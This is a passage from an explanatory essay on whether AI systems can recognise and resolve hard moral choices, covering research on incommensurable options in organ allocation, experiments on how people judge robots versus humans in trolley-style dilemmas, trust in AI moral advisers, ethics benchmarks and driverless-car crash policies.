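Wang's proposed remedy is to give a system several scoring rules with slightly different weights and let it prefer an option only if all the rules agree. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a torn person to a jury whose members disagree.

Suppose that any weight on years gained between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, and the program uses both ends of this range.

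| Patient | Years gained | Years waited | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| A with six more months | 10.5 | 2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

The first rule ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B, so the program marks the choice as hard. The choice is still hard when A gets six more months, although both rules rank A higher with the extra months than without them. Both rules rank C above B, so that choice is easy. If two patients were identical, both rules would rank them equally. The program can therefore distinguish hard, easy and equal choices, which neither of the other methods can do.

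Wang hasn't built such a system and expects it to be slower and more expensive. Somebody would also have to decide which weights are reasonable. With this range, the choice between A and B stops being hard once A would gain more than 12 years, and that boundary is no easier to justify than a single weight of 0.5. But a mistake about the range would often cause only an unnecessary or missing warning, while a single weight gives no warnings.

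The program would also behave the same way if one weight were correct but its designers didn't know which. Wang insists on distinguishing this case from one where no weight is correct. Nothing in the program records the difference, which depends on why its designers chose the range.

### Do these arguments apply to language models?

Bryce Goodman, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave an earlier and broader version of the argument in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Goodman points out that machine learning needs an *objective function*, which reduces success at a task to a single number. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, no single number can represent how they compare. Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve some choices.

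He was writing before ChatGPT, and his conclusion doesn't follow so easily for language models. The number used to train a language model measures something like how well it predicts text or how highly people rate its answers, not the strength of a patient's claim to a kidney. When Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned their models, "flip a coin" was one of the answers to predict, and the models learned to give it. So a system trained to maximise a number can still learn to label a choice as hard.

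Wang accepts that his argument may not apply directly to language models. An advanced model can call a choice hard and explain which option is better in which respect. But he thinks it is only playing the role of someone deciding, because it predicts text and has no stake in the outcome. For example, a model that helps a traveller choose between Lisbon and Barcelona won't visit either city itself.

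Wang rejects using the probabilities behind a model's words to measure whether it finds a choice hard. A model might give each of two options a 50% chance because it finds the choice hard, but it would also do so if it treated the options as equal or lacked information about them.

He also argues that no study has shown that a language model can distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones, and that observing its choices could never be enough to show this. The first claim fits the studies described here, none of which used a small-improvement test. A researcher could run one by asking a model to choose between A and B, with the option to decline, then improving A slightly and asking again. If the model declined both times but preferred the improved A to the original, it would at least not be treating A and B as equal.

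Wang would point out that such a result could come from uncertainty. But so could a person's answers to a questionnaire, and philosophers still disagree about whether ignorance is what makes choices hard. A reliable warning that a choice is hard would be useful to someone who asks a chatbot for advice, even if nobody could say what produced it. Current evidence gives little reason to expect reliable warnings, though all three sets of tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

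### Who resolves the choice?

After recognising a hard choice, an AI system would still have to resolve it, which Wang calls the *resolution problem*. By this he means starting with no preference and forming one by thinking the choice through, as Sartre's student might by deciding what sort of son or citizen to be. A person can rethink her priorities as she does this. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI system revise its goals in a comparable way, because even systems that adjust their own objectives do so under rules that people wrote.

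He isn't sure anyone should try to change this. A system that could rewrite its priorities might come to pursue goals that people don't share, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves, even if machines become able to.

Goodman is firmer, and his main example is a program that recommends job applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. If the program recommends exactly the qualified people, every qualified applicant has the same chance, but it recommends 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. To recommend 50 of each, it would have to reject 10 qualified men and recommend 10 unqualified women. Equal treatment of qualified applicants and equal recommendation rates could each reasonably be called fair, but the program can't achieve both here.

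Goodman thinks that such definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before the program can run. He thinks leaving that commitment to AI would be both impossible and wrong. The definitions do conflict, but that doesn't prove they are on a par, since one may be better for hiring. His practical point doesn't depend on parity, because somebody has to choose the definition either way, and the program will apply whichever one it is given.

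Chang accepts that machines will increasingly choose on our behalf, but proposes that they recognise hard choices and, in words Wang quotes, "halt [their] processing and await human input." Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her team's work on this idea. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would decide which values mattered most. That decision would shape how the system judged later cases. The team is also developing an app that uses a language model to help people recognise hard choices in their own lives and commit to an option. The project was to last one year and use simplified models.

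Wang objects that in many settings there is no time to ask anyone. A driverless car may face many choices that count as hard, and handing each one to the passenger would defeat the car's purpose and could cause accidents. He thinks similar problems would arise in automated trading and military uses. He also asks why AI should have to recognise hard choices when nobody demanded this of older software, though he grants that AI systems often do more varied work with less supervision.

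The objection about time is decisive for a car whose brakes have just failed, but it has little force when a hiring committee has a week to decide. Organ allocation is in between, because a donated organ deteriorates while people deliberate. When a decision must be made fast, people can still make the hard choices beforehand by setting the policy, as with the livers.

Where there is time, Chang's proposal depends on the machine picking out the right cases. A language model like those in the kidney study would hand over very few. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing the user several plausible recommendations and how often each one comes up, so the model would not have to decide which cases are hard. But if a model gives the same answer 99 times in 100, the user would see near-certainty about a question that divides people.

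## Do people expect machines to choose as a human would?

In cases like the switch, most people say that a robot, like a human, should save the larger number. But they are less forgiving when a robot does nothing than when a human does, and in some other cases, such as sharing out scarce resources, more people want fairness from a machine than from a human. "Expect" can also mean "predict", and someone can predict that a machine will choose fewer deaths without thinking that it should.

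### The robot in the mine

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots. Their dilemma sets the switch case in a mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will hit a wall, killing them all. Either a repairman or a repair robot, depending on the version, can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

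In two online experiments with a total of 316 people, participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. They generally thought the man was allowed to switch the train, but they blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports the same difference in blame in three more studies. People blamed robots more for inaction than for action, but blamed humans more for action. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) describes similar patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

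The evidence for the other half of the 2015 result has weakened. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises a 2025 report by Malle's team on thirteen studies, which found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas. The distinctive difference was that people blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Chance may explain part of the change. If the 316 people in the first experiments were evenly split, only about 80 judged each kind of agent in each experiment, and groups that small can easily differ by ten percentage points through random variation.

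People can apply similar norms to humans and robots but blame them unequally, because what someone should do is a separate question from how much to blame them for not doing it. A participant can think that both the man and the robot should save the four, yet forgive the man for freezing, because he had seconds to decide whether to kill somebody and most people can imagine failing to do it. Chen and Xie describe this as a degree of empathy that people extend to humans but not to robots.

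Other results also depend on which judgment people are asked to make. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, cite an experiment in which people judged humans and robots equally wrong, whether they acted or not. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes another in which participants gave humans and AI systems the same average ratings for morality and wrongness, but judged the AI's action in the switch case less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's.

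### Cases where the answers diverge

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of dilemma. In the mine, the lone miner's death is a side effect of saving the others. Chen and Xie report that judgments of humans and robots tend to be similar in such cases but differ when the victim's death is the means of saving the others, as on the footbridge. In a 2023 study by Chu and Liu, more people thought a robot should make that kind of sacrifice than thought a human should.

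One explanation, which Chen and Xie take from Kneer and Viehoff, is that most people already favour the sacrifice in the standard case, so support can't rise much higher for a robot. That can only be part of the answer, because about 73% of people want a human to switch the train, which leaves room for support to rise by 27 percentage points. The experiment that PsyPost describes doesn't fit this explanation, since it found a difference in the switch case and none in the footbridge case. The evidence on means and side effects is therefore unsettled.

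Kneer and Viehoff (2025) call it a *value fork* when people think a machine should choose differently from a human in the same situation. They found one in the allocation of scarce resources. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, for example, giving it to the one who would gain more produces the most welfare, but a lottery may be fairer. According to Chen and Xie's summary, people were more likely to say that an AI system should put fairness before total welfare than to say that a human should.

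The early robot experiments would suggest the opposite. If people simply wanted machines to be utilitarian, they would have wanted the AI to choose the larger benefit.

Rescues are another exception. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, in which a rescuer had to save either one innocent accident victim or the two people who had caused the accident. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the innocent person than of one that saved the two, and the paper found the same in a web survey of about 19,000 people. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) adds that the two people at fault were drunk, and that participants judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for saving one side than the other.

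So people don't seem to hold machines to one moral theory. They want a robot to save the larger number in the mine, to be fair with scarce resources and to favour the innocent at sea. Most of these findings fit a simpler description, that people allow a human more latitude. When two considerations conflict, people accept either choice from a human but expect a machine to make the right one.

Testing this would mean asking people whether *each* option is permissible for each kind of agent. If people give humans more latitude, more of them should say that both options are permissible for the man than for the robot. In most of the experiments here, participants judged only the sacrifice or the choice the agent had already made.

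This latitude probably shrinks when it is clear what the agent should have done. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, whether the agent was a human or a machine. That seems to contradict the studies of the mine, but every option there breaks some norm, and people who are unsure which norm matters more have a reason to be lenient.

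How people picture the machine may matter too. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) describes a set of more than 80 randomised experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The paper's own results suggest that this difference shrinks when people think a machine is more able to plan and act. An experiment about an "advanced" robot might therefore find a smaller difference than one about a simple machine, even if both used the same dilemma about miners on a train.

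### When the story mentions engineers

Most of these experiments don't mention the robot's makers. Chen and Xie tested what happens when the story does. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 US adults, with quotas to approximate the population by sex, age and ethnicity, and gave each of them one of four versions of the mine dilemma.

In the first version, a repairman stands at the switch, and in the second, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" does. The third uses the same robot but adds that the company's engineers programmed it. The questions in these three versions are whether the repairman or robot may send the train towards the lone miner, and whether he or it should. The fourth version has the same story as the third, but the questions are whether the engineers may program the robot to switch the train, and whether they should.

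| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The differences among the four versions are statistically significant for both questions (p = 0.034 for permissibility and p = 0.006 for "should"). The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the version had no effect, and researchers conventionally count a value below 0.05 as significant. The comparisons between pairs of versions are less clear-cut. Differences below are in percentage points, with p-values in brackets.

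| Comparison | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot against repairman | −0.1 (0.988) | +5.6 (0.143) |
| Robot with engineers mentioned, against robot | −9.2 (0.029) | −10.4 (0.008) |
| Engineers against robot | −8.1 (0.053) | −13.4 (0.001) |
| Robot with engineers mentioned, against repairman | −9.3 (0.027) | −4.8 (0.233) |
| Engineers against repairman | −8.2 (0.050) | −7.8 (0.058) |

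Four of the ten comparisons have p-values clearly below 0.05, one is right at 0.05, and five are above it. Each comparison is also another chance of a false positive. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005, and only the 13.4-point gap between the engineers and the robot would meet it.

Chen and Xie conclude that people judge the repairman and the robot in much the same way. They are right about permissibility, where the percentages are equal, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference of several points. On the "should" question, the robot's percentage was 5.6 points higher. With about 250 people in each group, that result is consistent with a true difference anywhere from 2 points lower to 13 points higher, so Malle's original finding could still be true in a milder form.

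The evidence that mentioning the engineers affects people's answers seems stronger if we combine the versions. About 71% of the people who read nothing about engineers thought it permissible to switch the train, compared with about 62% of those who read about them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. But this is a rough calculation on groups chosen after the results were known, so a new experiment would be better evidence.

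### Three things a designer could aim at

Chen and Xie use the experiment to distinguish three possible targets for anyone who wants a machine to behave in line with human morality.

- **Norms for humans:** what a person at the switch ought to do.
- **Norms for machines:** what an AI system at the switch ought to do.
- **Norms for designers:** what people ought to program such a system to do.

Research on value forks had compared only the first two. The third could differ from both, because a designer has time to think, isn't at the scene and makes a choice that will apply again. A company that designed a robot to choose as people want a repairman to choose might then build one that the same people think nobody should have built. Surveys alone can't answer the moral question of which target designers ought to adopt.

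The case for a separate third target is weaker than the case for the general idea. Participants judged the engineers much as they judged the robot when the story mentioned its engineers, with a gap of 1.1 points on permissibility and 3 points on "should." The reminder that people had programmed the robot seems to have changed the answers, whether participants were judging the robot or the engineers. The majority verdict was also the same in all four versions. Even in the version about the engineers, nearly two-thirds said they should program the robot to sacrifice the one miner, so a designer who followed the majority would build the same robot under any of the three targets.

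Chen and Xie suggest two explanations for the drop in approval. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, so people who would accept the repairman's single choice may still reject it as a rule. The other is that people object to handing such a decision to a machine, whatever the machine does.

All 1,002 participants explained their reasons in a sentence or two, and Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the replies by theme. Objections to a robot making life-and-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of replies about the robot, 12.4% when the story mentioned its engineers, and 5.6% of replies about the engineers themselves. If unease about delegation explained the low approval of the engineers, participants should have mentioned it more often when judging them. A standing policy therefore seems a better explanation for the engineers, while delegation may account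 for more of the drop for the robot. However, the replies were short and the sorting was exploratory.

An experiment could separate the explanations by telling some participants that the program will run for one day in one mine and then be deleted. Approval should recover if they object to the policy, but stay low if they object to delegation. It would also help to let participants answer that no robot should make the decision, because those who believed this in the existing study still had to say whether the robot should switch the train.

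The story also didn't say how the engineers had programmed the robot. They might have written an explicit rule to sacrifice one miner for four, or trained the robot on examples without choosing that result. Chen and Xie think people may judge a written rule more strictly because it seems more deliberate. Language models learn most of their behaviour from data, so the result for the engineers may not apply to the companies that train these models.

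### "Impermissible," but it should happen

The answers to the two questions didn't always match. Of the 333 people who said switching the train was impermissible, 89 also said the agent should do it. Another 43 people said it was permissible but the agent should not do it, which is consistent, since a permissible act can still be a bad idea. The 89 answers are harder to understand, because on the usual meaning of the words, nobody should do what is morally impermissible.

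Chen and Xie's first explanation draws on Bernard Williams. The duty to save four lives may override the ban on killing without cancelling it, so the best available act still violates that ban. They also offer a psychological explanation, similar to Cushman's, that a learned aversion to harming others leads people to judge the act "impermissible," while predicting its outcome leads them to judge that it "should" be done.

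There are also more ordinary explanations. Although the question asked about *moral* permissibility, some people may have been thinking of the law or company rules, and one participant's written reply mentioned severe legal implications. Others may have answered carelessly. But 89 people are about 9% of the sample, and the pattern was stable across the four versions, so it deserves a follow-up.

Even if all 89 meant what they said, they might not believe in genuine moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Chen and Xie didn't ask whether it was permissible to leave the train alone. Someone who called both options impermissible, and still said that the agent should switch the train, would hold a view close to the one Williams defended.

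A yes-or-no label loses this information, which is a practical problem for a machine's designers. From these same 89 people, a system would learn to leave the train alone if it were trained on answers to "Is it permissible?" but to switch the train if it were trained on answers to "Should it?"

### Should a machine decide at all?

People can have a view about what a robot at the switch should do and still not want a robot to make the choice. In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, including decisions about life and death. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, say that this aversion seems to come from a belief that AI has no inner experience. On this view, a machine that can't feel what is at stake shouldn't make the decision, even if it would decide well.

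Laakasuo argues that the aversion is more selective. People accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but object when a machine makes the same decision with the same consequences. Yet they accept it when either a human or a machine nurse disobeys an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. If people disliked all moral decisions by machines, they should have objected to the disobedient machine too.

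Of the two nursing decisions, forced medication imposes something on the patient, while refusing the order protects him from it. People may accept a machine's decision as long as it leaves the person alone. That preference would conflict with how people judge robots in trolley-style dilemmas, where they blame a robot for leaving everyone alone and letting four or five people die.

### Trusting a machine's advice

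Having a machine only give advice might remove the objection, because a person still makes the final choice. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett studied *artificial moral advisers*, which are AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions.

In the first study, 1,008 people in Britain each considered two dilemmas. In one, a person was killed as a means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby to save a group in hiding. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Participants gave their own answer and then read an adviser's. Half of the advice appealed to the greater good, and the other half was that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Some participants believed the advisers were human experts, and others believed they were AI systems.

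The AI advisers gave the same advice as the human advisers, for the same reasons, but people trusted them less, were less willing to rely on them again and were more willing to blame anyone who followed their advice. Even when people agreed with the advice, they were less likely to expect to agree with the adviser next time if it was an AI.

When the death was a means of saving others, people also trusted advisers who recommended the sacrifice less than those who rejected it. When the death was a side effect, people trusted advisers who recommended the sacrifice more, but largely because most participants favoured it themselves (70%, compared with 42% when the death was a means). After Myers and Everett adjusted for participants' own opinions, advisers who rejected the sacrifice were trusted more in both kinds of case.

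A second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about impartial concern for everyone. In one, an engineer must choose between spending a week building houses for a charity and spending it with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. People again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but in these dilemmas the difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for participants' own opinions. The difference remained when the advice was to kill, and it was larger for human advisers than for AI.

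Part of the reason may be that people expect utilitarian advice from an AI. Participants were more surprised when an AI adviser rejected the utilitarian option than when it recommended it, and the reverse was true for human advisers. But they didn't trust the AI more for giving the advice they expected. Their expectation also isn't especially accurate, since language models in the tests by Cheung and colleagues usually endorsed doing nothing when a better outcome conflicted with a moral rule.

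Myers and Everett see a possible use for this. People think less of a human adviser who suggests sacrificing someone, so the adviser may prefer to keep quiet, whereas an AI could raise the option with fewer social consequences. That would help only if people then weighed the suggestion for themselves, which they may not do. Myers and Everett cite a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in which advice from ChatGPT changed how acceptable people found the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma. The advice had the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. People who say they trust a machine less may therefore still be influenced by it just as much.

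The distrust also seems to weaken when people judge the advice itself first. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes an experiment in which Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School compared ChatGPT's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist." Participants who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. In a further study, people who had resisted taking advice from a chatbot became more accepting as they saw the quality of its reasoning. Appiah attributed the result to ChatGPT's persuasiveness and to its finding a "cultural average." However, advice columns rarely deal with decisions about killing, and an average is least helpful when readers are evenly split.

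## Should human choices be the standard for machines?

Human judgment is the best available evidence about how machines should treat people, but that doesn't mean a machine should copy what most people choose. The majority may be wrong, and on the hardest questions there may be no clear majority. A driverless car also chooses under different conditions from a bystander at a switch.

Some engineers already propose using human choices as the standard. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) would train a driverless car's crash decisions by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a system according to which of its outputs people prefer. The car is meant to learn ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers prescribe it. But the proposal has a utilitarian version, which minimises casualties, and a Kantian version, which forbids using a person merely as a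 means, so whoever picks the version settles much of the moral question for everyone else.

### The case for matching people

No instrument can measure whether a machine's moral choices are right. Philosophers test their theories against firm judgments about cases, and utilitarians who distrust those judgments still rely on other ones, such as that everyone's welfare counts equally. A developer who sets aside other people's judgments must rely on her own, which may be no better.

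This is a stronger argument for considered judgments, which people reach after reflection and debate, than for first reactions. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that the philosopher John Harris criticised the Moral Machine on this point because he thinks societies should settle questions of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons.

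Choices that people recognise are also easier to predict and challenge. A cyclist can guess what a car will do if it drives as people drive. If a kidney goes to another patient who has waited longer, the patient who missed out can check the dates and complain if they are wrong. But a machine doesn't have to imitate people to offer these benefits. A car that always braked in its own lane would be more predictable than a human driver, and a published formula is easier to challenge than a doctor's hunch.

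People who bear a risk also have a claim to be heard about it. In a passage Nyholm quotes, the Moral Machine's creators add the practical argument that driverless cars may eventually prevent many deaths, but only if people are willing to use them. Even a policy that all ethicists endorsed would achieve nothing if the public disliked it so much that they kept driving themselves. They conclude that AI ethics must be "at least cognizant of public morality."

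That conclusion counts against policies that people would refuse to live with, but it gives no reason to choose the most popular of several acceptable ones. It also gives the most influence to people who might buy or ride in a driverless car, although pedestrians who will never do either still face some of the risk. Their claim to be heard depends on fairness, which may require protecting them from a policy that most people like.

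### Which human choice?

Even if 81% of people would turn the trolley, that doesn't settle whether they would be right to. A developer who wants to base a policy on the survey needs a further premise, such as that the majority is usually right or that it is entitled to decide. The first premise is doubtful when answers shift with the wording and order of the questions. The second is more plausible, but even if a majority may set a speed limit, it isn't obviously entitled to put its own members' lives before a minority's.

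The same people can also want incompatible things. Nyholm describes research by the Moral Machine team in which people thought their own driverless cars should always save the passenger, but other people's cars should minimise total harm. No manufacturer can satisfy both wishes for everyone, because each owner would want their car to save its passenger while everyone else would want that same car to minimise total harm.

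When people disagree, a machine could copy either the majority or the spread of opinion. In the survey of 42 countries, average support for pushing the man off the footbridge was 51%. A machine that copied the majority would push him every time, and the views of the other 49% would have no effect. A machine that copied the spread would push him at random 51% of the time. Human bystanders vary because their consciences differ, but a machine that varied in this way would be treating identical cases differently for no reason. Varied answers may suit a chatbot showing someone the range of opinion, but they are hard to defend in a machine that acts.

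### Could evolution have misled everyone?

Even unanimous agreement might be poor evidence of how machines should choose. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, separate the technical problem of making an AI system follow certain values from the normative problem of choosing those values. Engineers often assume that the answer to the second is human preferences, which are convenient because social scientists can measure them and engineers can represent them mathematically. But some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record is bad enough that a powerful system following human preferences might cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one.

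Dale and Saad then consider *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which use the origin of our values to cast doubt on them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. The argument about values has the same structure.

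1. Natural selection did much to shape people's values.
2. Natural selection doesn't track moral truth. It favours whatever helps organisms reproduce.
3. So the fact that people hold a value gives little reason to think it correct.

A *local* argument of this kind applies only to certain values. François Jaquet, for instance, targets the values that come from favouring our own species. If he is right, the strongest preference in the Moral Machine, for sparing humans over pets, becomes suspect. But debunking a reaction removes only one reason for a choice and doesn't show that the choice is wrong. Someone could still defend sparing humans by arguing, for example, that a person who dies loses more than a dog does.

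A *global* argument applies to all moral values, which makes it less useful to critics of the human standard. If every value is suspect, a developer has nothing better to put in place of public opinion. She might tell the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, but that decision would rest on a value judgment that the argument also undermines. Another reply is that moral facts themselves depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Evolution would then have shaped the facts along with the attitudes, and there would be no independent truth that people could have missed.

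Dale and Saad acknowledge that all these arguments are extremely controversial, but add that even an unsound argument can affect how confident a developer should be. How much confidence she needs depends on what the machine can do. A personal assistant that affects hardly anyone but its owner may reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Crash policies fall in between, because strangers bear part of the risk.

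### Is there an answer key?

In machine learning, a *benchmark* is a set of test questions and a way to score the answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a program's score is the share it labels correctly. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes how researchers came to treat the Moral Machine in a similar way, with its crash scenarios as the questions and the public's choices as the correct answers.

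LaCroix objects that such a score measures agreement with survey respondents, though researchers often present it as a measure of how ethical a program is. Edmond Awad, the first author of the Moral Machine study, had described its original purpose as purely descriptive. A month after the study appeared, he and two of his co-authors helped write a proposal to automate ethical decisions by combining people's votes on such dilemmas.

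LaCroix's main argument is that moral dilemmas have no right answer "by design", so using them to check whether a program chose correctly is a category mistake. Foot invented her tram driver to help people think about abortion, not to settle what a tram driver should do. In LaCroix's view, a pair of cases such as the switch and the footbridge supports only the conclusion that if your intuitions about the two differ in a certain way, then a certain principle explains why, so someone with different intuitions hasn't answered wrongly.

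LaCroix's argument goes too far if it covers every case in the trolley literature. He restates it as a claim that dilemmas are difficult by design, but a difficult question can have a right answer. Thomson changed her mind about the switch because she thought she had been wrong. The transplant case has been part of the literature since the trolley problem got its name, and nearly everyone agrees that the surgeon should not cut up the healthy patient. So LaCroix gives a good reason not to grade programs on questions that still divide thoughtful people, but a weaker reason not to test whether a program would cut up a healthy patient.

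LaCroix also considers that people who deny objective moral facts might reply that social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics anyone can measure, so the Moral Machine's data are the right tool. He accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring more than acceptability.

LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark needs correct answers, so an ethical one presupposes *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Many philosophers reject that view. Emotivists hold that moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that they are all false.

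One objection is that a program might learn morality even if there are no moral facts, just as it can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses although there are no unicorns. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures exist and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, data about morality can only describe preferences or conventions. They accept that someone could build a benchmark for those.

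Their last argument applies even if moral realism is true. No set of test questions can include all of the world's endless rare situations. This matters more for a self-driving car than for a chess program, because a mistake in an unfamiliar situation may kill somebody rather than lose a game.

That is a reason not to treat a high score as proof of good conduct, but it applies to every safety test, and people don't consider driving tests worthless. The argument about realism undermines the word "ethical" more than the tests themselves. A researcher can report that a model agreed with 80% of a sample of American adults without making any claim about moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics" and stating whose values they are. This is more honest, but someone still has to decide whose values a machine should follow.

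### Does a car ever face a trolley problem?

Using human choices as the standard for machines also assumes that both face the same choice. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that driverless car crashes differ from trolley cases in important ways. The bystander in a trolley case knows exactly who will die under each option, but engineers have to plan for harms whose probability and severity they can only estimate. Philosophy teachers also tell students to ignore whether the bystander would go to prison, whereas after a real crash people immediately ask who was responsible.

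Real victims may also differ in how much they are to blame. The people on Thomson's tracks are all equally innocent, but in traffic one person's recklessness may have caused the danger. According to Nyholm, both Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm think that such a person may be liable to bear more of the risk. A survey in which all the victims are equally innocent can't show how much more of the risk that person should bear.

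Others doubt that the dilemma will arise. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018, as Nyholm reports, that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash would also be moving too fast to make a meaningful choice about whom to hit. Rebecca Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), argues that the car should always make its best emergency stop, because tyres have limited grip and steering uses some of the grip that braking needs. The Moral Machine excluded this solution by stipulating that the brakes had failed. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts that any driver or driverless car will ever have to solve a trolley problem.

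Two early fatal crashes support these doubts, because neither involved a car choosing between victims. In 2016, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode drove into a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the man in the car. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to LaCroix, the software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

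The companies treated the failures mainly as engineering problems. Google, whose car had hit a bus in 2016, promised software that would better predict what buses do. Tesla promised better detection of white trucks on sunny days, and Uber suspended its tests in Tempe. These few crashes from 2016 to 2018 show that a car can kill people when there is no dilemma, though they can't rule out trolley-style crashes since then.

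Rare events may also add up at a large enough scale. The Freewheeling blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley-style case arose once every 12 billion miles, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would still be about 1,000 a year.

Geoff Keeling's reply to the sceptics, as Nyholm summarises it, doesn't depend on such cases being common. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a simplified gas and is useful even though real gases don't obey it exactly. Similarly, a case whose outcomes are known for certain can help people work out what matters to them. For example, Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White use the early articles by Foot and Thomson to argue that crash policies should distinguish between people already involved in a dangerous situation and people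 who are not.

Keeling's reply works for identifying principles but not for setting quantities. An engineer might conclude from an idealised case that a car shouldn't kill someone on the pavement to save its passenger, but she can't use that case to decide whether the car may expose that person to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying.

### An invented policy for ten million trips

A made-up example shows how a choice between risks differs from a choice between certain deaths. Suppose a company's cars make 10 million trips a year, and on one trip in 1,000 somebody steps into the road too close for the car to stop, which makes 10,000 emergencies a year. The company can program its cars to brake in their lane, or to brake and swerve. The table gives the chance that each person dies in a single emergency and the expected number of deaths a year. Assume one person is in each position and nobody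 else is at risk.

| Person at risk | Brake only | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the road | 0.50% (50 deaths) | 0.20% (20 deaths) |
| Passenger | 0.02% (2 deaths) | 0.10% (10 deaths) |
| Person on the pavement | 0% (0 deaths) | 0.08% (8 deaths) |
| Total deaths a year | 52 | 38 |

1. In a single emergency, the most likely result under either policy is that everyone survives. No car ever faces a choice between one certain death and another.
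2. Over a year, swerving saves 14 lives on balance. It prevents 30 deaths in the road but causes eight more among passengers and eight on the pavement.
3. A passenger's risk of dying rises from one in 5 million trips to one in a million. She might accept that, especially if she often walks along the same roads.
4. The people on the pavement faced no danger from these emergencies until the company chose to swerve. Foot would ask whether the company may injure them to help somebody else, and Hübner and White would ask whether they were involved.

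The company's choice therefore resembles the switch case, although no individual car's choice does. This supports Keeling, but the example also supports Nyholm and Smids, because the comparison depends on estimates that the company may not be able to make. If the risk to the person on the pavement were 0.22% instead of 0.08%, swerving would kill 20 + 10 + 22 = 52 people and lose its advantage. In the first 1,000 emergencies, the company should expect 0.8 pavement deaths at the lower risk and 2.2 at the higher one. If one or two people died, the company still couldn't tell which estimate was right.

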